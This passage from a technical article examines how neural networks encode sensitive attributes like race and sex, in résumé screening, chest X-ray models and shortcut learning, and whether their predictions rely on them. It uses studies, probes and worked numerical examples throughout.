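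The 81% figure describes the résumés and is not direct evidence about any network that later screens them. A screening model receives the same clues as the classifier and could easily encode gender, but its scores would not necessarily depend on it. When the researchers tested screening, the gap between men's and women's scores, averaged over the whole sample, was close to zero. However, female candidates did worse in some male-dominated occupations and better in some female-dominated ones, much as the invented sorting rule sent women to the warehouse and men to finance. The pattern also varied by model, and stating the gender outright did not always have the same effect as signalling it through a name. Instructing the models to be gender-neutral left much of the bias in place. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) describes the biases as accumulating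 from the writing of the CV to the shortlist.

Deleting information about a sensitive attribute can still help. *Bias in Bios* (2019) reports a test on classifiers that predict people's occupations from their biographies. For each occupation, the researchers compared the share of women and the share of men whom the classifier correctly placed in it. Removing first names and gendered pronouns narrowed the gaps between these shares without reducing overall accuracy, but significant gaps remained, and they tracked the existing gender imbalances in the occupations. The remaining gaps are consistent with a classifier that relies on proxies for gender, but they don't prove it, because men and women in the same job may also describe different work.

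One response is to delete more. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) removed gendered information in stages while trying to preserve what was relevant to the job. It started with names and email addresses, then removed words such as "waitress" and "salesman", then hobbies, then any other features that predicted gender. Finally, it removed a gender "subspace", a set of directions, from the numerical representation of the text. Each stage is harder to justify than the one before. Removing pronouns loses no information about whether someone can do a job, but removing words that predict gender might also remove descriptions of their skills.

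### Reading race from chest X-rays

Résumés contain clues that a person can recognise, but neural networks can also predict race from medical scans, which radiologists widely assumed contained no usable clues to it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained standard image networks to predict patients' self-reported race from three large collections of chest X-rays, covering about 209,000 patients in total, and from smaller collections of CT scans, mammograms and other images.

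They measured success by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For Black patients, this is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher "Black" score than a randomly chosen patient from another group. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On X-rays the networks reached 0.91 to 0.99, even when the test images came from a different collection than the training images.

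Gichoya and colleagues then tested possible proxies for race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55. Diagnoses reached at most 0.61, and breast density combined with age also reached 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. When the researchers removed bone density information, the AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95. The networks also predicted race from images so degraded by filtering that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. In most cases, the networks predicted race almost as well from a ninth of the image as from the whole. The researchers concluded that making a model "colorblind" by removing features that encode race could be impossible in medical imaging.

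The networks discussed so far were trained to predict race, which hospitals don't need. A network trained only to detect disease might also learn race, which would be more worrying. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the same study. They trained a network to detect disease in chest X-rays, removed its final layer and froze the rest. They then trained a new final layer, effectively a probe, to predict race from the frozen network's activations. It reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. The AUC was 0.83 when they started from a network trained to recognise when two scans came from the same patient.

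Other researchers had already found that X-ray models wrongly declared Black patients healthy more often than White patients. Gichoya and colleagues combined this finding with their own and wrote that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes by race. That is a claim about reliance, but their experiments measured encoding, and they acknowledged that they had not established any new disparities.

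### Three ways two predictions can be related

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) replied in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that a network's features can be useful for predicting race for reasons unrelated to how the network predicts disease. They distinguished three scenarios, which they illustrated with coloured shapes, though patients work equally well as examples. Suppose the last hidden layer has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$.

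In the simplest scenario the tasks share nothing, because disease depends only on $x_1$ and race only on $x_2$. A network trained to detect disease does not need $x_2$, and if it keeps only $x_1$, a probe for race will do no better than chance.

In another scenario the tasks share features but weight them differently. Take four invented patients from groups A and B:

| Patient | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Disease score, $x_1 + x_2$ | Group score, $x_1 - x_2$ |
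|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, group A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ill, group B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Healthy, group A | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Healthy, group B | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A probe that learns to subtract $x_2$ from $x_1$ identifies the group every time. The disease readout adds the two features, so the differences between the groups cancel and ill patients get the same score whichever group they belong to. The output therefore doesn't rely on the group, even though the layer encodes it perfectly. Nobody could remove the group information by deleting a feature, because the disease score depends on both.

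In the remaining scenario, the outputs are correlated. If most ill patients in the training data belong to group A, much the same weighted sum predicts both illness and group, so a network that learns to predict one partly learns to predict the other. The disease score may well use group information in this case. Real cases can fall anywhere between no correlation and complete correlation.

Training a new final layer on frozen features can't distinguish shared features from correlated outputs, because the new layer learns its weights independently of those in the disease readout. If the disease readout relies on a sensitive attribute, the new layer should be able to predict that attribute, but successful prediction doesn't prove that the readout relies on it. Glocker and colleagues compared the method to a medical test that catches every case but has an unknown rate of false alarms.

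They showed how severe the problem is by running the same test on networks that could not have learned anything about race from X-rays. The figures are AUCs for identifying each group in CheXpert, a public collection from which they used 127,118 scans of 42,884 patients.

| Network that supplied the frozen features | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model, trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
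| Disease model, trained only on White patients | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A network trained on photographs of objects and animals, with no medical scans, produced features that predicted race as well as the disease model's features did. Even a network with random weights scored well above 0.5, because scrambling an image at random leaves much of its information recoverable. A score of about 0.78 on these data is therefore not evidence that training for disease taught the network anything about race. The photograph-trained and random-weight networks provide the kind of baseline that Garg proposed for probes.

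### Three better tests

Having rejected the retrained layer as a test of use, Glocker and colleagues combined three other methods.

The researchers rebalanced the test data because a model that ignores race can still make different errors in two groups if the groups differ in age or in how many of their members are ill. They first set each model's threshold so that 20% of all patients who did not have a given label would wrongly receive it. On CheXpert, the "no finding" label, which in effect marks a patient as healthy, went to 23% of ill Black patients. When the researchers resampled the test set so that the racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and similar rates of disease, that rate fell to 20%, the same as for everyone else.

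Rebalancing did not remove the gap for pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. On the rebalanced data, the model detected 72% of effusions in Black patients, 78% in White patients and 80% in Asian patients. It was also slightly worse overall at ranking Black patients by likelihood of effusion. The question was whether the model performed worse for Black patients because it used race.

To test whether race helped to predict disease, the researchers trained a network to predict disease, sex and race at the same time from one shared set of features. If race helped, adding race labels should have improved the disease predictions, but those predictions hardly changed. A probe also read race from the ordinary disease model less well than the combined network predicted it, with an AUC about 0.17 lower on average. This is evidence against another explanation for why the labels didn't help,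 which is that the ordinary model had already learned to encode race without them.

They also inspected the features in the last hidden layer directly. Because this layer has 1,024 dimensions, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions, or components, along which the activations vary most. They then plotted the patients along the first four components. In the ordinary disease model, the first component separated ill patients from healthy ones, and race and sex showed no obvious pattern. In the combined network, sex dominated the first component, disease the second, and race the third and fourth. Because the components are at right angles, this arrangement looked like shared features with different weights.

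Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the disease models used race, but warned that their methods could miss weak links. That caution has some basis, since the distribution of the model's effusion scores differed significantly between Black and White patients even in the rebalanced data. Rebalancing also can't correct wrong labels. If doctors had systematically missed effusions in one group, the model would learn those mistakes, and they would count as correct in the test data.

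In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) applied the same methods to a proprietary model, with a more worrying result. The model was trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, and hospitals could use it as a ready-made source of features. They compared sexes and racial groups along the three PCA components that mainly captured disease. Ten of 12 comparisons showed significant differences, against four of 12 for an ordinary disease model. Classifiers built on the ready-made features performed 10.7% to 11.6% below their own average at detecting effusion in Black patients, and 6.8% to 7.8% below it at identifying women with no finding. When the directions that separate ill from healthy patients also separate men from women, correlated outputs become the likelier explanation. This evidence is still observational, because nobody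 altered the information about sex to see whether the diagnosis changed.

### Does less encoding mean less bias?

If encoding a sensitive attribute affects fairness, networks that encode it more strongly should treat groups more unequally. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from Boston, varying the diagnosis, the sensitive attribute, the training method and its settings. For each model, they measured how well a probe could predict the attribute from the frozen features, and how much the rate of missed illness differed between two groups (the fairness gap).

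The two measures rose together across models, with a correlation of 0.82 for the "no finding" label and age, 0.71 for effusion and race, and 0.59 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and sex. The largest gaps, up to 30 percentage points, were between age groups.

Yang and colleagues noted that encoding an attribute does not necessarily make a model unfair, but they interpreted the correlations as evidence that models use demographic information as a shortcut. The correlations are better evidence than a single probe score, because a score that any network would reach can't explain why models that encode the attribute more strongly have larger gaps. But the correlations don't isolate a cause, since a setting such as the learning rate could affect both the encoding and the gap. The gaps also came from the same hospital's data, where differences in age and illness can produce unequal error rates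 without any shortcut, as Glocker and colleagues had found.

Deliberately reducing how much a model encodes the attribute comes closer to an experiment. Some of the models used adversarial training, in which a second network tries to predict the attribute from the main network's features while the main network learns features that make that prediction fail. Within the Boston data, ordinary models had gaps between groups, including one of about 20 points for an enlarged heart between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Adversarial training and some other corrective methods nearly closed the gaps with little loss of overall accuracy, but the reliability of the fairer models' probabilities tended to differ more between groups.

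Fairness in Boston often did not carry over to other hospitals. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute that the researchers examined, models that were fairer in Boston were less fair elsewhere. In three more, the relationship between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was positive but weak. When one model went the other way, from California to Boston, its gap between men and women grew from almost zero to 3.2 points, because errors rose by 3.9 points for women and only 0.8 for men.

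Yang and colleagues then asked how a hospital should choose a model if it can't test on the data the model will be used on. They compared several selection rules across 42 settings in five outside collections. Choosing the model whose features contained the least information about the attribute led to smaller average gaps than choosing the model with the smallest gap in Boston. An adversarial method did best among the training methods.

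This is the strongest evidence in the X-ray dispute that reducing encoding has some benefit. It is indirect, because adversarial training produces a different network, which may be fairer for other reasons. Only one of the five outside collections records race, so just eight of the 42 settings involve it, and the rest concern age or sex. The paper reports p-values as small as $10^{-117}$, which 42 settings can't yield. The researchers appear to have calculated them from 1,000 resamples of the same results, so they overstate how certain the finding is.

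*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined CheXzero, a model trained on X-rays paired with doctors' reports instead of disease labels. On 666 scans, CheXzero matched or beat radiologists at detecting three conditions, but its performance varied more between demographic groups than theirs did. The researchers then trained a single probe on the model's frozen features, using 480 scans with equal numbers from each group, and asked three experienced radiologists to judge the same patients' age, sex and race. The probe reached an AUC of 0.92 for female patients, 0.94 for patients aged 18 to 40 and 0.78 for Black patients, while the radiologists were barely better than chance at judging race.

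Yang and colleagues suggested that this encoding could explain the missed diagnoses, but the comparison with radiologists doesn't show that the model uses the information. The 0.78 for Black patients matches the figure Glocker and colleagues got from a network trained on everyday photographs. The two studies used different scans, so the match may be a coincidence, but without a similar baseline for CheXzero, we can't conclude from the 0.78 that its training made race easier to read.

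### Important features can be faint

Several of these methods assume that information a network uses will be prominent in its activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested that assumption on networks whose correct behaviour they knew exactly.

They trained a small network on lists of 32 ones and zeros to give two answers. The easy answer just copied one of the inputs. The hard answer was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The network learned both perfectly, and each determined exactly one output, so they mattered equally. The researchers measured how strongly the network represented each feature by the share of the variation in its activations that the feature explained:

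$$R^2_f = 1 - \frac{\text{variation left over after predicting } h \text{ from } f}{\text{total variation in } h}$$

The easy feature explained far more of the variation than the hard one, and its share kept growing long after the network had learned it. Features learned earlier also tended to explain more of the variation, and a feature present in 10% of the examples explained less than an equally difficult one present in 50%. The pattern held broadly in transformers and image networks, although some designs reversed it. For example, one type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, even though colour was easier to learn.

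Lampinen and colleagues also checked that the faint feature determined its output. They calculated the average difference in activations between inputs with and without a feature, then added or subtracted that difference. Pushing activations along the hard feature's direction flipped every hard answer and left the easy answers unchanged. Flipping the hard answers also took a smaller push than flipping the easy ones, so output can be more sensitive to a faint representation than to a strong one.

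The first few principal components can miss information that a network uses. In the small network, the first two components reflected only the easy feature. When the researchers kept just those two, the network still got every easy answer right, but its accuracy fell to chance on the hard ones, which needed at least four components. Glocker and colleagues plotted four components out of 1,024 dimensions, so race could have affected the diagnosis without appearing in their plots, especially in CheXpert, where only 7% of the scans came from Black patients. Their comparison of the models' final scores avoids this problem because it measures the output directly.

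A prominent feature may also be one that the network hardly uses. Lampinen and colleagues could read the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from an untrained network, much as Glocker and colleagues could read race through random weights. But prominence may influence classifiers trained later on the network's activations. Lampinen and colleagues trained such classifiers on the finished network to predict a label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. A hospital that trains its own classifier on ready-made features could similarly end up with one that relies on an easily read attribute, even if the original network did not use it.

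### Removing the information to test its use

Amnesic probing is a more direct test of reliance. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced it in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). The idea is to make a network "forget" a property and see whether its behaviour changes. It works in steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations.
2. Erase the direction that the probe uses, so that all inputs have the same value along it.
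3. Train a new probe on what remains and erase its direction too, repeating until no linear probe does better than guessing.
4. Run the rest of the network on the altered activations and compare its outputs with the originals.

Unlike adversarial training, this leaves the network's weights alone, so it tests the network in question instead of building another one.

Elazar and colleagues used it to remove grammatical information, such as a word's part of speech, from BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They then measured how often BERT still found the right word. Its accuracy fell sharply when they removed part of speech but barely changed when they removed information about where phrases begin and end, even though probes could read that information well. Across the properties they tested, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model depended on the property.

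The main objection is that erasing a property can damage other information. Suppose two coordinates in a network carry a gender cue $x_1$ and an occupation cue $x_2$, and the network's salary estimate is simply $x_2$. It doesn't use the gender cue. But if women in the data more often hold certain jobs, a probe for gender will use occupation as well, perhaps with weights of 0.8 on $x_1$ and 0.6 on $x_2$. Erasing that direction turns the salary estimate into

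$$x_2 - 0.6\,(0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2) = 0.64x_2 - 0.48x_1$$

For someone with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the estimate drops from 1 to 0.16. It drops because the procedure damaged the network's information about occupation, but a researcher could easily conclude that the network had relied on the gender cue. The altered estimate also depends on $x_1$, although the original did not.

The risk of damaging other information grows with the number of directions erased. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and for some properties the procedure had to remove hundreds of them. Elazar and colleagues therefore ran two controls. In the first, they erased the same number of random directions to see how much damage any removal of that size would do. In the second, they gave the model the correct value of the erased property and retrained it briefly. If its performance recovered, the missing property probably explained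 the earlier drop.

In the salary example, removing random directions would not expose the problem, because they have no particular connection with occupation. Telling the network each person's gender again would be more informative. This would restore only the part of the occupation information that gender predicts, so the salary estimate would stay poor. That would suggest the procedure had removed something besides gender.

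The test can also miss real reliance on gender, because it removes only what a linear probe can read. A later layer might still use gender information that only a nonlinear function can recover, so an unchanged output is weak evidence that the network ignores gender. The test's result is more convincing when it erases few directions and the researcher has checked that occupation and other relevant information are still readable afterwards.

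## How weights make an output depend on a sensitive attribute

In the last step of a network, a researcher can calculate reliance on a sensitive attribute without erasing anything. This step, the readout, is a weighted sum, so its weights determine exactly how much of a difference between two groups reaches the score.

Write $z$ for the list of activations in the last hidden layer, $w$ for the readout weights and $b$ for the offset:

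$$f = w \cdot z + b$$

Let $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ be the average of $z$ over the people in group 0 and group 1. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so group 1's average score is $w \cdot \mu_1 + b$ and group 0's is $w \cdot \mu_0 + b$. Subtracting one from the other gives the gap:

$$\bar f_1 - \bar f_0 = w \cdot (\mu_1 - \mu_0) = \sum_j w_j\,(\mu_{1j} - \mu_{0j})$$

The offset is the same for both groups, so it cancels out of the gap between their average scores. Each neuron contributes its readout weight times the difference between the groups' average activations. Suppose one neuron is on average 2 units more active for men and has a readout weight of 0.5, while another is 4 units more active for men and has a weight of −0.25. The first adds 1 to the gap and the second subtracts 1, so men and women get the same average score even though both neurons encode sex.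 The gap is zero whenever $w$ is at right angles to $\mu_1 - \mu_0$, however far apart the two averages are.

### What the formula leaves out

A gap in average scores may reflect a real difference between the groups, as it did under the rule that recommended everyone with five years' experience. A researcher can check whether equally qualified people get different scores by computing $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ among people with the same qualifications, but this requires an unbiased measure of qualification.

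Equal average scores also don't guarantee equal decisions. Suppose the network recommends everyone who scores above 0. If four people in group 0 score −1, −1, −1 and 3, and four in group 1 score 1, 1, 1 and −3, both groups average 0, but the network recommends one person in group 0 and three in group 1.

The formula is exact for the last hidden layer of any network with a linear readout, but it does not carry over to earlier layers. Take a network with one hidden layer, whose neurons have incoming weights $u_{jk}$ and outgoing weights $v_j$. For a given input, the effective weight of input $k$ on the score is

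$$\sum_{j\ \text{active}} v_j\, u_{jk}$$

and the set of active neurons changes from one input to the next. The medical neuron from earlier, for example, lets a change from "he" to "she" reach the score only in medical texts. Such a network has no single weight on gender that an auditor could look up.

### A worked example with two neurons

Let $q$ be a person's qualification and $s$ their group, 0 or 1. Suppose the last hidden layer has two neurons, and each mixes the two quantities:

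$$h_1 = 2q + s, \qquad h_2 = q + s$$

Anyone can recover the group exactly, since $2h_2 - h_1 = s$. A probe would find it with perfect accuracy. Whether the score depends on it is up to the readout:

| Readout weights on $h_1$ and $h_2$ | Score | Gap between equally qualified people |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | $q$ | 0 |
| (1, 0) | $2q + s$ | 1 |
| (0, 1) | $q + s$ | 1 |
| (1, −1), with $h_1$ set to zero | $-q - s$ | −1 |

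With weights (1, −1), the network gives equally qualified people the same score regardless of group, even though both of its neurons respond to the group. Glocker and colleagues described this case, shared features with different weights, for X-rays. In general, weights $(\alpha, \beta)$ give the score $(2\alpha + \beta)q + (\alpha + \beta)s$, so the group term drops out only if $\alpha + \beta = 0$, and checking whether the model is fair in this sense requires both weights.

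The last row of the table shows how ablation can mislead. A researcher who finds that $h_1$ responds to the group might switch it off to remove a suspected bias. In the fair model, this creates a gap of one point against group 1 and reverses the ranking, so that more qualified people score lower. Fixing $h_1$ at its average instead of zero only adds a constant, which leaves the same gap. Switching off $h_2$ would give $2q + s$, a gap of one point in the other direction. Either experiment would show that the neuron affects the gap, but the researcher could easily conclude that it caused a bias the intact model never had, so the comparison has to include the gap before ablation.

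Now suppose the groups differ in qualification, with an average $q$ of 3 in group 0 and 2 in group 1. The average activations are $\mu_0 = (6, 3)$ and $\mu_1 = (5, 3)$, which differ by $(-1, 0)$. The fair readout (1, −1) produces an average gap of −1, all due to qualification. The readout (0, 1) produces an average gap of zero because it gives everyone in group 1 an extra point, so an auditor who checked only the group averages would prefer it even though it relies on the group.

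### Why training produces such weights

Nobody chooses these weights by hand. Training nudges them, step by step, in whatever direction reduces the network's errors. For a yes-or-no label $y$ (1 or 0) and a predicted probability $p$, the standard logistic loss changes the readout at each step by

$$\Delta w = \eta \times \text{average of } (y - p)\, z$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A neuron's weight rises if the neuron tends to be more active on examples where the prediction is too low. The rule contains nothing about why the neuron is informative, so activations that carry race or sex gain weight whenever race or sex helps to predict the label.

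The simplest cause of this is biased labels. If past managers gave group 1 an unearned half point, their decisions followed $q + 0.5s$. In the two-neuron example, a readout of (0.5, 0) reproduces those decisions exactly, so training on them would favor that readout.

A network can also come to rely on a sensitive attribute when the labels are correct. In shortcut learning, a network uses a spurious feature, which predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task, unlike the core features that determine the right answer. *Towards Debiasing DNN Models from Spurious Feature Influence* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a classifier that sorted sentences into angry and joyful, trained on data deliberately altered to be biased against women. For a sentence about a woman who feels irritated, a method that estimates each word's influence on the prediction found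 that "woman" had about as much influence as "irritated".

How much a network comes to use a shortcut depends partly on speed. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which a core part and a spurious part of the network learn side by side. At the start of training, their speeds are proportional to

$$\text{core: } \beta^c \qquad\qquad \text{spurious: } \beta^s\,(2\alpha - 1)$$

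Here $\beta^c$ and $\beta^s$ are the strengths of the core and spurious features, and $\alpha$ is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. Suppose the spurious feature is three times as strong as the core feature. If it agrees with the label 80% of the time, its learning speed is $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$, compared with 1 for the core feature, so the network learns the spurious feature faster even though it is less reliable. At 60% agreement, its speed drops to 0.6 and the network learns the core feature faster.

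LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved a stronger result for a small but real type of network, with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and ordinary training. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s. The correct label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither entry is useful without the other. The third entry agrees with the label in most examples and can be used directly. Similarly, success in a job might depend on how two skills combine, while a single word reveals the applicant's sex.

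In their analysis, the shortcut grows through a feedback loop between two layers of weights. The rate at which a neuron's incoming weight on the third entry changes depends on the neuron's outgoing weight, and vice versa. After a very short initial phase, the two weights have the same sign and each makes the other grow, so the shortcut strengthens exponentially. Learning slows down once the network classifies most examples correctly with a wide margin, because the term $(y - p)$ is then close to zero for those examples. By then the shortcut dominates, and the correct feature stays weak.

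The theorem shows that as the inputs get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on those where it doesn't. This happens even when the network has enough data that it would learn the correct rule if there were no shortcut. The proof requires the share of these disagreeing examples to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. LaBonte and Muthukumar report preliminary evidence that if this share stays constant, the network eventually learns the correct rule without forgetting the shortcut.

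Earlier experiments by Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, fit this milder picture. The researchers trained small networks on unlimited artificial examples and varied how simple the shortcut was and how often it agreed with the label. The networks learned the core feature more slowly when the shortcut was simpler or more reliable, but they eventually learned it perfectly, even when the shortcut agreed with the label 99% of the time. With limited data, this delay led to worse performance. For some kinds of feature, the networks learned the core and the shortcut at the same time. Several methods for removing bias identify neglected examples by assuming that networks learn shortcuts first, and Qiu and colleagues showed that these methods can fail completely when that assumption is wrong.

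In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) used photographs of faces to test whether race or sex makes a particularly easy shortcut. They built training sets in which ethnicity, gender and age each predicted the label perfectly, so a network could get every answer right by using any one of them. They then tested the networks on faces where these cues pointed to different labels. Three quite different types of network all relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, and the order held across repeated runs. When the researchers left ethnicity out of the matching cues, the networks relied most on gender.

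Scimeca and colleagues link this to a parallel experiment on simple shapes, in which networks relied far more on colour than on shape, size or orientation. They conclude that networks tend to favour skin colour, and they attribute the order of preference among cues to simplicity. Far more settings of a network's weights compute a simple function than a complicated one, so training is more likely to find a simple one. The face experiment did not isolate skin colour from other facial features, and the three cues together could not fully account for the networks' accuracy, so the networks also used some unlabelled cue. Real data rarely offer three perfect cues, but the result suggests that when a sensitive attribute and a legitimate one predict the label equally well, a network may rely more on one than the other.

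Simplicity bias, a model's tendency to learn simple rules, can disadvantage a group even without a shortcut. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, consider a dataset in which a simple rule classifies one group's examples but the other group's need a complicated one. Separate models trained on each group would already be more accurate on the easy group. Training one model on both groups widened this gap in accuracy, an effect they call difficulty amplification.

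### Retraining only the readout

If a network learns both the core features and the shortcut, its reliance on the shortcut may come mostly from how the readout weights them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network as usual, then discarded its readout and froze everything else. They then fitted a new readout on a small set of examples with equal numbers from every combination of label and spurious attribute, so that the attribute no longer predicted the label.

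One of their tests used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task is to tell whether a person is blond. Blond women make up 14% of the training images and blond men only 1%, so being male is a good clue that someone isn't blond. Another used CivilComments, a set of online comments that a network sorts into toxic and neutral. There, mentions of groups such as women, Muslims or Black people can act as the shortcut. In Waterbirds, an artificial benchmark, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbirds appear against water.

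| Dataset | Worst group's accuracy, before and after | Average accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 46.9% to 88.3% | 95.3% to 91.3% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% to 70.1% | 92.1% to 87.2% |
| Waterbirds | 74.9% to 92.9% | 98.1% to 94.2% |

Average accuracy fell because the shortcut had helped the network classify the majority. The large gains for the worst group show that the frozen layers already contained most of the information needed to classify those people correctly.

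The researchers also checked this on Waterbirds without retraining anything. A network trained without any images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water was right only 38.4% of the time on its worst group. When they replaced the background with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds without backgrounds. The first network had learned to recognise the birds, but the background had more influence on its output.

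How well the new readout works depends on the examples used to fit it. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated reports that retraining helped even with imbalanced examples. They found that the benefit came mainly from better balance between the groups, and that retraining on examples as imbalanced as the original training data brought no improvement. Their experiments didn't support their initial hypothesis that the benefit came from how training compresses a network's features. An employer who refits a readout on more records with the same imbalance should therefore expect little improvement.

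Balancing the sample can't correct biased labels either. If the managers' decisions followed $q + 0.5s$, the readout (0.5, 0) also predicts them perfectly in a balanced sample, so refitting would produce the same biased scores.

### What stays mixed in the last layer

Researchers disagree about how cleanly the last layer separates shortcuts from core features. Qiu and colleagues found that the neurons in their networks split into two sets, one for shortcuts and one for core features, and that retraining worked mainly by reducing the readout weights on the shortcut neurons. If that were generally true, a network could be repaired by reducing the influence of its shortcut neurons.

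Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, studied a network that sorts photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. Nearly half of the benign images contain a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, but none of the malignant ones do. Some neurons in the last layer responded only to the patch and some only to the lesion, while others responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Retraining set about 96% of the readout weights to zero but kept some of these mixed neurons.

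In a follow-up, *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (2025), the same researchers scored each neuron by the share of its focus region in the image that lay inside the patch. Retraining raised accuracy on the worst group from 37% to 71%, but the average neuron score barely changed, from 0.40 to 0.39. They concluded that retraining recombines neurons without truly eliminating the shortcut.

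That conclusion may not follow. In the two-neuron example with readout weights (1, −1), each neuron still encodes the group just as strongly, but the output score doesn't depend on the group at all. The neuron scores measure only encoding, so they don't show whether the output still relies on the patch.

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured this reliance directly. Each image had a handwritten digit, which served as the shortcut, in one half and an object such as a car in the other. They replaced each half in turn with one from another image and recorded how much the output changed. The object accounted for 69.9% of the total effect in the original network and 81.6% after they retrained the readout. It accounted for 95.6% in a network trained on data where the digit was not predictive. Relative to that network, retraining the readout removed a little under half of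 the excess reliance on the digit.

A readout can cancel an attribute only if different neurons mix it with the useful information in different proportions. If the neurons had been $h_1 = 2q + s$ and $h_2 = 4q + 2s$, every readout would give some multiple of $2q + s$, and retraining the readout could not separate qualification from group. Chew and Wang traced much of the mixing in their networks to average pooling, a common step just before the readout that averages each feature over the whole image. Before that step, individual locations mostly responded to either the digit or the object. When they replaced the plain average with a learned weighted average over locations and trained it together with the readout, the object's share rose to 95.2%. This works because the digit and the object occupy different places in the image, but a person's sex and hair colour are harder to separate by location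 in a photograph of a face.

The readout also can't recover information that the earlier layers didn't keep. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports a similar test in which the digit predicted the label perfectly during training. Retraining raised accuracy from 49.24% to 68.12%, compared with 87.75% for a network without the shortcut. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that their method weakened when the correlation was perfect and the shortcut was much simpler than the core feature.

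Removing the part of the network responsible for the dependence can also reduce accuracy. Le and colleagues found and cut the connections that handled patches in the skin network. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch then fell from 57% to about 49%. The connections had evidently also carried information about malignancy, much as $h_1$ carried information about qualification.

### Training for parity can strengthen the encoding

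Developers can penalise unequal treatment during training instead of repairing a network afterwards. Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022), in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, found that this usually makes the network encode the sensitive attribute more strongly.

They trained image networks for demographic parity by adding a penalty to the ordinary loss:

$$\lambda \left( \text{average of } \sigma(f) \text{ in group 1} - \text{average of } \sigma(f) \text{ in group 0} \right)^2$$

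The function $\sigma$ maps each score to a value between 0 and 1, so the averages behave more like rates of positive decisions. Lohaus and colleagues note that other researchers' methods constrain raw distances from the decision boundary instead and have been criticized as ineffective. The eight invented scores above show why, because a few extreme values can balance the averages while the decisions stay unequal. A larger $\lambda$ enforces parity more strictly.

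The experiments used nine of CelebA's labels, such as "smiling", "young", "male" and "attractive". For each of the 72 pairings of a target with a different protected attribute, the researchers trained networks at 12 values of $\lambda$, then trained a probe to predict the protected attribute from each network's frozen last layer. They left out networks that gave almost everyone the same answer. In 71 of the 72 experiments, the probe's accuracy tended to rise as parity became stricter, and in 62 the trend was statistically significant. When the target was "attractive" and the protected attribute was "male", the probe's accuracy rose by more than 8 points, to 98%.

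The pattern also appeared with a smaller network and on another face dataset. It was less consistent for massaging, which changes some of the training labels before training to equalise the groups. In one of 24 combinations tested with massaging on the smaller network, the encoding became significantly weaker as parity increased.

A network trained normally classifies women as attractive more often than men, because the training labels do. The penalty pushes the network to equalise these rates. To do this while losing as little accuracy as possible, training has to raise the scores of borderline men and lower those of borderline women, which is possible only if the last layer distinguishes men from women.

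This seems to be the opposite of the X-ray results, where models that encoded an attribute more strongly had larger fairness gaps. But the X-ray gaps were in rates of missed illness, and some of those models used adversarial training, which penalises the encoding itself. Lohaus and colleagues did not expect such methods to show the same pattern in the last layer. How strongly a network encodes an attribute is therefore a poor measure of its bias unless one also knows how the network was trained and which fairness gap is being measured.

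### A readout with the group built in

Strong encoding of sex doesn't prove that the parity-trained networks used it to make predictions. To test whether they did, Lohaus and colleagues built a network that explicitly uses sex and checked whether the others behaved similarly.

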